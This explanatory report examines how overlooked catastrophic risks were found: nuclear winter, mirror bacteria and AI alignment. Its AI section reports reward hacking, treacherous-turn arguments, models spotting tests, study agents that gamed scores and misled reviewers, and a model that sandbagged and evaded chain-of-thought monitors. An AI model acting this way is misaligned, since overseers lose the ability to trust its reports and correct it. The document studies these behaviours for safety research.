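Research has narrowed the uncertainty most on the climate response. Ross notes that studies largely agree that enough soot, if it gets high enough, would cause substantial cooling. Uncertainty about the amount of fuel narrowed and then widened again. In 1990 Turco and colleagues put it below about 50%, but the National Academies later concluded that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in the countryside. Building materials have changed since the older surveys, and researchers now also study wars in regions those surveys did not cover. Researchers have not settled how high the soot would rise.

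The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It ran no models and did not estimate the cooling from any scenario. It judged the uncertainty to be greatest at the start of the chain, in the fires, and at the end, in how society would respond. It recommended that different teams run the same cases to compare their models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

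That advice suits a planner who needs a typical forecast, but for existential risk the extreme cases matter most, even if they are unlikely. The committee also did not rank its many recommendations. The dispute between the laboratories suggests that research on fires should come first, because if soot from city fires mostly stays low in the atmosphere, the later questions about climate and food matter much less.

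### The experiment nobody can run

A decisive test of nuclear winter would require burning many cities, so researchers have had to use substitutes, each of which tests only part of the causal chain.

In August 1985, scientists took measurements at a planned forest fire near Chapleau, Ontario. It covered 1,600 acres, or about 6.5 square kilometres, compared with about 13 square kilometres for the Hiroshima fire. The Ontario fire burned dead trees rather than the plastics, asphalt and oil that make city smoke so black. Volcanic eruptions provide a test of how the climate reacts to particles in the stratosphere, but volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, while soot absorbs it.

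The bombing of cities in the Second World War caused firestorms. Supporters of the nuclear winter hypothesis estimate that the five largest city fires produced only about 5% of the smoke in the 100-bomb scenario, too little for the instruments of the time to detect cooling. The lack of recorded cooling is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

Sagan and others warned that the 1991 oil fires in Kuwait could have effects far beyond the region, but most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were local. The wells were spread out and their fires did not merge into a firestorm, so the smoke had less chance of rising. The failed prediction doesn't refute nuclear winter, but it is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how high smoke will rise. Large wildfires have since sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further. This confirms that the mechanism exists, but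 not that burning cities would supply enough soot to cool the world.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

Experts took 37 years to notice what smoke from a nuclear war might do, so they may be missing other dangers now. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) develops this argument from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, which are most of the risks that now worry him.

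Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century from unforeseen human causes at about 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Unforeseen causes account for between a sixth and a fifth of the sum of his estimates. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the figure at 0.1%, less than a thirtieth of Ord's but still ten times their estimate for any known risk except AI. Neither estimate is based on a count of past surprises.

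Dickens distinguishes dangers that are already possible from those that will need new technology. Nuclear winter was possible for decades before anyone described it, so more thought might have revealed it sooner. But it is an imperfect example of an unknown risk, because anyone who feared nuclear war in 1960 already knew of the danger and had overlooked only one of the ways it could kill people. Stefan Schubert, a reader of Dickens's essay, suggested that the familiar categories may be broad enough to include most future surprises. On that view, researchers should look for overlooked mechanisms within known risks, as Crutzen and Birks did, before they look for entirely new risks.

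Dickens was no more than 50% confident in his argument. People may overestimate dangers they don't yet understand. A powerful AI might also matter more than any unknown technology, because it could take control of the future or protect people from other risks.

He also had trouble turning the argument into a plan. He tried to list every kind of existential catastrophe and gave up after about a dozen entries, such as people worldwide no longer wanting children. The entries were too vague to study, and a list with enough detail would have been too long to finish. A funder can't estimate the difficulty of a problem that nobody has stated, and so can't use the models of expected return to decide how much to spend.

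A successful search could also do harm. The discovery of nuclear winter was fairly safe to publish because it showed that smoke from a nuclear war could ruin the attacker's own harvests, which gave countries another reason not to start one. A cheap way to kill everyone would be far more dangerous to publish, since somebody might use it. Researchers can't know which kind of discovery they will make until they have made it, and by then several people may know about it.

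For these reasons, Dickens thinks the most direct response is to make civilisation more robust in general, though he suspects that known risks are easier to reduce. Food reserves, for example, would help if a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact ruined the harvest, and nobody has to predict which of these will happen.

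## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. A warning about mirror organisms was published in 1992, but people who study global catastrophes gave mirror bacteria little attention until 2024. The scientists who raised the alarm that year thought it would take at least another ten years to make one. The danger will arise only if somebody chooses to make them.

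### Why handedness might matter

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, which have the same parts but don't fit the same glove. Chemists call this property *chirality*, or handedness, and Louis Pasteur discovered it in the 1840s. Life mostly uses one form of each molecule. Organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed amino acids. There are a few exceptions, such as the right-handed amino acids that bacteria put in their cell walls.

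If every part of a bacterium were mirrored, the parts would still fit each other, so the cell should work as well as the original. But its molecules would no longer fit those of other organisms, so it would interact with them differently.

The human immune system relies on such fits at several stages. White blood cells called macrophages detect bacteria with receptors, most of which are handed. They swallow a bacterium, cut its proteins into short pieces and display the pieces to T cells, which help other cells make antibodies. The receptors might not detect mirror molecules, and the cutting enzymes might not work on mirror proteins. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

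Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Plants and other animals also rely on handed molecules for defence, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria almost certainly couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would themselves have trouble using some food, because many nutrients are handed too. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow. The researchers could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial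 fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

### From a letter to an inquiry

In 1992 a team of chemists announced the first mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University responded in a letter to *Science*, warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes their advice that anyone who synthesised life would "need to consider these matters in detail before getting started." A 2010 article in *WIRED* made a similar point about mirror life's lack of predators and diseases. Neither warning led to a sustained study.

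*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. They hoped the cells could make long-lasting drugs and teach biologists about the origin of life. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was "cool", and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

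As with nuclear winter, the relevant knowledge was spread across fields that had little contact. The chemists making mirror molecules and the biologists building artificial cells didn't know how much progress the other group had made, and neither group had asked immunologists about the danger. Public funders in the United States, China and Germany supported mirror biology before anyone had properly studied the risk.

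That study began with a private funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone on its staff suggested mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began to fund biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included looking into mirror life. He grew more worried as he read about immunity and microbial predators.

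In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and infectious-disease specialist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who couldn't either. From late 2023, a growing group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

Several of them changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He became concerned when he considered the earlier stages, since the body might never detect the infection. Glass felt ill when he realised that two decades of his own work might contribute to a catastrophe. Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to explore mirror cells, said she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risks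 herself.

These changes of mind are good evidence that the argument is serious, because some of the scientists had to give up a long-standing goal. They are weaker evidence that it is correct. The experts were judging the same reasoning, often after hearing it from the same few people, so their opinions were not independent. Experts who remained unconvinced would also have been less likely to sign the article.

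The article, which had 38 authors, appeared in *Science* in December 2024 alongside a 299-page technical report. Most of the authors said they had been sceptical at first. The article recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The authors did not think laboratory containment was a solution, because accidents happen even in secure laboratories and somebody could later remove any safeguards built into the organism. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

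### The open problems in 2024 and 2026

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on mirror biology at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the article's authors had helped found. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion and lists the technical questions participants raised. The list reflects the views of individual speakers, not a consensus.

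| Main question in 2024 | How it had changed by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Would immune systems stop mirror bacteria? | Split into how quickly they would respond, what repeated exposure would do, and what insects and plants could teach researchers |
| Could mirror bacteria survive and spread outdoors? | Split into how they would compete for food, what would eat them, and how they would evolve |
| Would medicines help? | Partly tested, with indirect experiments on antibiotics |
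| How soon could somebody make one? | Still disputed, including whether natural barriers might prevent it |
| Which related research should stop? | Split into how to define the terms, where to set stopping points, and what evidence to require at each |

Participants also asked whether mirror organisms, or traces of them, already exist in nature, and which microbes now live in soil, fresh water and the sea. Without that baseline, nobody could tell how a mirror organism had changed the mix of microbes. Some speakers also warned of survivorship bias. Biologists mostly study organisms that have survived, so their data may make survival look easier than it would be for a newly created organism.

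By 2026 researchers had not settled any of the five main questions. They understood the questions in more detail, mainly because ecologists and immunologists had joined a discussion begun by chemists and synthetic biologists. One participant thought it was still too early to choose measures for reducing the risk, whereas "Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) argued against waiting for better evidence before banning the creation of mirror bacteria.

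### The dispute over immunity

The critics' best evidence is that some immune defences don't depend on handedness. In a talk at the workshop, Kamat (2025, in *Mirror Image Biology*) distinguished these from the receptors and enzymes that would have difficulty with mirror molecules. Reactive oxygen compounds, for example, damage microbes of either handedness. Kamat thought these defences would remain effective but might be slower.

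She included antibodies among them. This doesn't fully answer Hand's concern, because an antibody that fits a mirror protein is of little use unless the body makes enough of it. The body usually needs T cells for that, and T cells respond to the cut pieces of protein. In *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, a talk to immunologists, Stamper (2026) reported that published studies mostly found weak or absent T cell and antibody responses. Many of these studies are old, and their samples may have contained some ordinary amino acids, which could explain some of the weak responses.

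These results support the 2024 article, but they come from isolated peptides and proteins. A whole bacterium also has sugars, fats and DNA, which the immune system might react to. In a letter responding to the article, Derda and colleagues suggested that the immune system might recognise mirror glycans, the chains of sugar on the surfaces of cells. Critics note that glycans already occur in both forms in nature, even in germs. In *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, Sweere (2026) agreed that some reactions to glycans might still work, as might complement, a group of blood proteins. But she thought infections might resemble those in people with severe immune deficiencies, who can die early even when they lack only one important part of the immune system.

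Handedness could also make mirror bacteria less harmful. The UK government's science office pointed out in 2025 that many germs cause disease using molecules that fit their host's, for example to get into its cells. Mirror versions might not fit. The office said nobody knows how far this would offset the bacteria's ability to evade immunity. The American Association of Immunologists' news service reported that the chemist David Perrin also criticised what the warning said about immune defences, the molecules that bacteria use to cause disease, and the prospects for drugs (AAI, 2025). But according to the 2024 article, a bacterium may not need specialised molecules to cause disease if nothing stops it from multiplying.

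Critics have also questioned whether mirror bacteria would be safe from predators. At the workshop, the biotechnologist Andrew Ellington said that some single-celled organism could probably start eating them, according to the National Academies' *Chirality and Its Possible Origins* (2026). An online essay, *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, cites research on natural bacteria that can digest mirror-image glucose. A reply noted that the technical report had already discussed this kind of evidence. Even if mirror bacteria had a predator, they would still spread if they divided faster than predators killed them.

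### Testing a danger without making it

The most direct test would be to expose an animal to a mirror bacterium, but that would require making an organism that may be dangerous. Researchers have found a safer way to test drugs. Chemistry works the same way if every molecule is mirrored, so an ordinary antibiotic should affect a mirror bacterium just as its mirror image affects an ordinary bacterium. Researchers can therefore make the mirror-image drug and test it on ordinary bacteria.

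*Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that the mirror version of the antibiotic aztreonam lost most of its effect on ordinary bacteria, which implies that ordinary aztreonam would be a poor treatment for a mirror infection. A reviewer called the method a reasonable substitute for tests on mirror bacteria but said the conclusion was still an inference. The reviewer also wanted better proof that the samples contained no ordinary aztreonam, since a trace of it could have explained the slight remaining effect.

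The same method doesn't work for immunity, because researchers would need a mirror-image animal to expose to an ordinary bacterium. They can instead give mirror molecules to ordinary animals or lab-grown tissue, as some workshop participants proposed. The results could refute parts of the argument. For example, a strong and lasting antibody response to several pure mirror proteins would be reassuring. But tests on separate molecules can't show exactly how an animal would respond to a living mirror cell.

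### Which research should continue

Both sides want most of the existing research to continue. Adamala and colleagues proposed no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for medicine, or on most work on artificial cells of ordinary handedness. They also supported research on immune responses, detection and countermeasures, as long as it was open and did not bring anyone closer to making a mirror bacterium. They wanted to ban work aimed at making one and to prevent anyone from producing a few of its most important components.

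Scientists disagree about research between these extremes. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and fears that a broad moratorium would hold back useful medicine. Much of the argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop research before anyone made a mirror ribosome, while Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome could produce drugs more efficiently than existing methods. He wants guidelines that cover all risky synthetic molecules, not just mirror ones.

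The two sides need different amounts of evidence for these decisions. Suppose mirror bacteria would bring $10 billion of benefits unavailable any other way, while a catastrophe would destroy all future economic activity, which the Future of Humanity Institute valued at $2,000 trillion. Creating them would then be a bad bet if it raised the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 200,000. Ellington put mirror organisms at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but even someone that doubtful could support a ban on creating them. A ban on mirror ribosomes might deprive patients of useful drugs, so a better estimate of the risk would matter much more for that decision.

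Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, warned the workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. She was drawing on the debate over editing human genes, in which scientists called for a pause until society reached a consensus, without defining what would count as one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* proposes stages at which researchers would stop and reassess the risks before going further. This would preserve the option to continue, but it would require agreeing on the stages before researchers reached them.

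Many people who follow the issue are unsure how large the risk is. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports a poll of about 125 people at another workshop. About 36% said they didn't know the level of risk. Participants disagreed about prohibition, but 80% wanted governments to consider regulation now. People who attend such a workshop are probably more concerned than most scientists.

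### Funders and governments

Ornes reports that major philanthropic organisations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. But an undated page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, found that no major international funder outside government had yet adopted specific restrictions. The two accounts may cover different dates or count different funders. Coefficient Giving, which helped to start the inquiry, now invites proposals on how to govern such technologies.

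Public bodies have mostly discussed the risk without making binding rules. In July 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo noted that nobody could enforce it. Germany's biological safety committee recognised the potential danger and supported further discussion. In 2025 the research service of the US Congress reviewed the scientists' call for a moratorium but did not endorse it, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks in March 2026. That July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had still not set out policy responses.

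The people who raised the alarm have also organised or paid for much of the discussion since. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop and sponsored the immunology session at which Stamper and Sweere spoke. Critics took part in the workshop, and the British, German and UNESCO reviews were separate from the fund. It would still be useful for someone unconnected to the fund to pay a team to look for flaws in the argument.

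### Why early research was cheap

The decisive early work was reading, telephone calls and arguments among specialists, so it needed no new laboratory or expensive experiment. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for scientist-led discussions of the threat. The grant covered only part of the cost, since Open Philanthropy had been funding work for years and dozens of scientists gave their time. Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that making mirror life might cost $500 million to $1 billion. The inquiry probably cost a very small fraction of that.

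The field was also small enough for a newcomer to make a difference. Smith said that a person could probably become their country's expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months. He has an interest in recruiting people, but his estimate is plausible because a newly described risk has few experts.

Scientists also had more time to decide than the physicists in 1939, who had only weeks. According to the 2024 article, somebody could make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, the 32-year gap between the Purdue letter and the article probably did little harm. But during that time several scientists spent part of their careers working towards something they later wanted to ban, and a review by a few immunologists in 2019 might have prevented some of that.

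Agreement was easier because nobody was selling mirror bacteria. CFC manufacturers had factories and customers to protect, and biologists in 1975 wanted to use recombinant DNA right away. By contrast, chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* quotes Jonathan Jones, one of the article's authors, as saying that scientists can refrain from creating the bacteria "without sacrificing any important scientific research".

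A ban on creating mirror bacteria would be harder to maintain if they became cheaper to create. The UN advisers noted that progress on mirror molecules could lower the cost of producing a mirror microbe. If the cost halved every five years, a $500 million project would cost about $8 million after thirty years. Many more organisations could then afford it, and only one would need to ignore the ban to create the danger.

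## AI alignment

People can now check some of the early forecasts about AI alignment against the capable AI systems that companies have built, whereas scientists can still only infer what a mirror bacterium would do.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a smarter-than-human system as aligned only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This is a higher standard than requiring only that AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, which would count a system that faithfully helps a tyrant as aligned.

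Misalignment also differs from error. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), describes an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The agent has made a mistake, but it would be misaligned if it knew, in a broad sense, that it was causing harm its developers didn't intend.

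### What researchers thought they had to solve

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda for MIRI when they thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent cooperates when programmers correct its design. They chose problems that few others were studying, that allowed some immediate progress, and that would be unsafe to delegate to machines later.

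Four of their six topics were about reasoning itself. One was how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself when it can't predict everything the successor will do. Formal proof doesn't easily solve this. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proof has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way.

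Soares and Fallenstein justified their abstract work on alignment with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence before anyone built it.

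MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) announced six supporting papers, one for each topic in the agenda. By July 2016, MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on a second agenda, on systems that learn from data.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase in order to clean faster, which is a *side effect*, or close its eyes so that it sees no mess, which is *reward hacking*. Its owners can't inspect every room in detail, so they need *scalable oversight*, a way to train it with only occasional careful checks. *Safe exploration* means trying new things without doing anything dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Under *distributional shift*,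 methods the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss these problems without bringing in superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative. MIRI still found a fair amount of overlap between this list and its own two research agendas.

Large language models had appeared by the time of the next list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It added the honesty of a model's answers, abilities that developers discover only after training, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 list defined safety more broadly than the 2016 list did. DeepMind's 2025 plan has two main parts, on misuse and misalignment.

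| Problem | 2014 | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a system the right goal | Value learning | Side effects and reward hacking | Value learning and the gaming of imperfect measures | Training with good oversight |
| Judging work that people can't easily check | Not a separate topic | Scalable oversight | Part of the work on gaming | First step of the plan for misalignment |
| Deception | Expected from advanced agents by default | Brief warning about agents that notice traps | Honesty and hidden behaviour | Included in misalignment |
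| Accepting correction or shutdown | A main topic | Brief mention | Brief mention of self-preservation | Monitoring and restricted access, in case training fails |
| Unfamiliar situations | A general aim | Distributional shift | Rare events and deliberate attacks | Robust training |
| Harm done while learning | Not a main topic | Safe exploration | Not a main topic | Not a main topic |
| Theory of ideal reasoning | Four of six topics | Cited as related work | Not a main topic | Not a main topic |
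| Deliberate misuse by people | Raised as an ethical concern | Left to other researchers | Detecting misuse and cyberattacks | One of two main areas |

Later lists of alignment problems do not include the theory of ideal reasoning as a separate topic, although its questions had not been fully answered. In 2016 MIRI announced a major breakthrough on one part of it, how to reason under uncertainty about logical facts. Scalable oversight became more prominent, going from one of five problems in 2016 to the starting point of DeepMind's plan for addressing misalignment.

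More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers the risks of general-purpose AI, including loss of control. According to the report, reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

### How language models redrew the map

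The lists of 2014 and 2016 mostly describe an agent that learns to maximise an objective its designers wrote down. Such an agent learns about human life only from that objective and its training, so the designers of the cleaning robot would have to anticipate everything the robot shouldn't break. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and in doing so learns that people mind when somebody breaks their vases. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave as they wish, and they can tell it what they want in ordinary English.

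This made some of the older problems less pressing. Safe exploration matters less when a model does most of its learning from text, where a wrong guess harms nobody. Side effects also seemed less urgent for a system that only answered questions, but they became a concern again when companies let models operate computers. OpenAI now tests whether its models make unauthorised transactions or lose data while carrying out a task. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra includes these tests, along with tests of whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of the model, a danger that hardly arises for a robot that doesn't process text.

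Developers also have to find out what a model has learned, because they didn't write its goals or abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 models, which became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had specifically trained them for it.

Many recent models write out their intermediate steps in words before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. This was an unexpected advantage, because researchers in 2014 had no such steps to read and were planning for agents whose reasoning might not involve words at all.

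### Difficulties foreseen by theory

Early alignment researchers claimed that people could foresee some difficulties by reasoning, before any system showed them. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a page from a website on alignment theory, explains that they thought this necessary because an AI might behave well until it reached some level of ability and badly after that. If the AI had not planned the change, even someone who could read its earlier thoughts would find no warning there. The extreme case is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. The page argues that if even one such turn is real, people must find it by theory, because they would not survive finding it by experiment.

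Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general abilities will grow without large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually, even if progress is very fast in calendar time. This would make experiments more useful, because developers could test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few. But gradual growth in ability doesn't guarantee gradual change in behaviour. A prisoner who gets a little stronger each day may obey until he is strong enough to escape, and then escape that night. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI would want to escape at all, which can't be determined from steady improvement in test scores.

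Arbital also concedes that nobody had described precisely what level of ability would make the problem of self-referential reasoning catastrophic. A forecast without that detail can't be proved wrong. Anyone who lists enough difficulties will also be right about some of them, and there is a risk of remembering only those. A fairer test is to look at specific claims that researchers published before the relevant systems existed.

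Reward hacking is the clearest example of a successful forecast. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. A decade later, Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before. The 2016 forecast extended a pattern that researchers had already seen on a small scale. Agents had won video games by exploiting bugs, and both the 2014 and 2016 lists cite a program from 2002 that was supposed to evolve an oscillator but instead evolved a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

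A second forecast has partly come true. Soares and Fallenstein warned that good behaviour in tests is not enough, and that punishing an agent for trying to take control might only teach it to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this with digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was watching, and with the Volkswagen cars that cheated emissions tests. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, which they must do before they can behave differently in tests. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. It is still disputed whether any model would use this ability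 to wait for a chance to take control.

### Whether human values proved easy to convey

The third forecast, about human values, caused the most argument. Soares and Fallenstein thought it "implausible if not impossible" to write out everything an operator intends in a form a machine could use. They proposed that machines learn values from labelled examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise cats, but expected this to be difficult too. A system trained on many examples of happy people labelled "good" might learn to classify anything human-shaped with a smile as good, and fill the world with smiling dolls.

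When asked, language models can explain why a smiling doll is no substitute for a happy person, and they give sensible answers to many questions about what people would want. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this was evidence against the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year, could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

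The 2014 agenda gives each of them some support. It warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them, just as humans understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. But the agenda also listed technical problems in getting a machine to learn values, such as how to spot ambiguities in its training examples. Developers got models to learn a great deal about human values without first solving those problems in general. The agenda therefore overestimated how much special work this learning would take, while its warning about motivation has been neither refuted nor fully confirmed.

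Small failures show that a model can have the information it needs to behave well but lack the motivation. A *sycophantic* model gives in to a user's false belief. In tests of deception, a model under pressure makes a false statement even though its other answers suggest it has the correct information. However, developers can often reduce such failures with more training, which would be surprising if motivation were as hard to influence as the pessimists fear.

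### Automated repairs for ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of this kind of repair AI agents could do by themselves. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it and had five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

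Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate monitor then checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about half an hour. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests of each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero.

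The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. The gains varied widely between failures. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, according to Anthropic, but only 23% and 29% in two comparison runs on sycophancy.

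Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on deception the human figure was 20%. However, the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The stronger case for the agents is their cost, which was about $4 an hour, excluding the training hardware, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the people.

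The repairs lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The headline result does not reflect this. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points on this test.

A second experiment came closer to the situation that worries people most, in which developers must align a system more capable than the one helping them. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were very close in ability, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

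Other results support this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some disguised harmful requests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem close to scalable oversight. However, the same blog reports that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

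Soares and Fallenstein had thought it unsafe to give this sort of work to an AI with reasons to manipulate its programmers. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that danger by choosing failures that a benchmark could score, so nobody had to trust the agents' judgement. Their agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In ten it copied the format of a test into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts did more than one of these things. No cheating attempt became one of the study's reported methods, but the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

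### Better behaviour and less visible reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported mixed results on its alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also stayed within its authorised limits more reliably.

OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. The model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and includes less incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

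The two findings are hard to combine. If a monitor that used to catch 80% of a model's bad actions now caught 40%, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved as before. Such a large loss seems unlikely in ordinary work, because OpenAI saw the evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade. It also found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent text. Still, a developer who relies on a monitor to measure alignment needs to know how well the monitor works, and OpenAI concluded that people must develop ways of checking models beyond reading their chains of thought.

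Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the method and taking it further. Models might then eventually reason in ways that people couldn't read at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard, but one company's refusal could defeat the effort, as with Szilárd's plan for secrecy.

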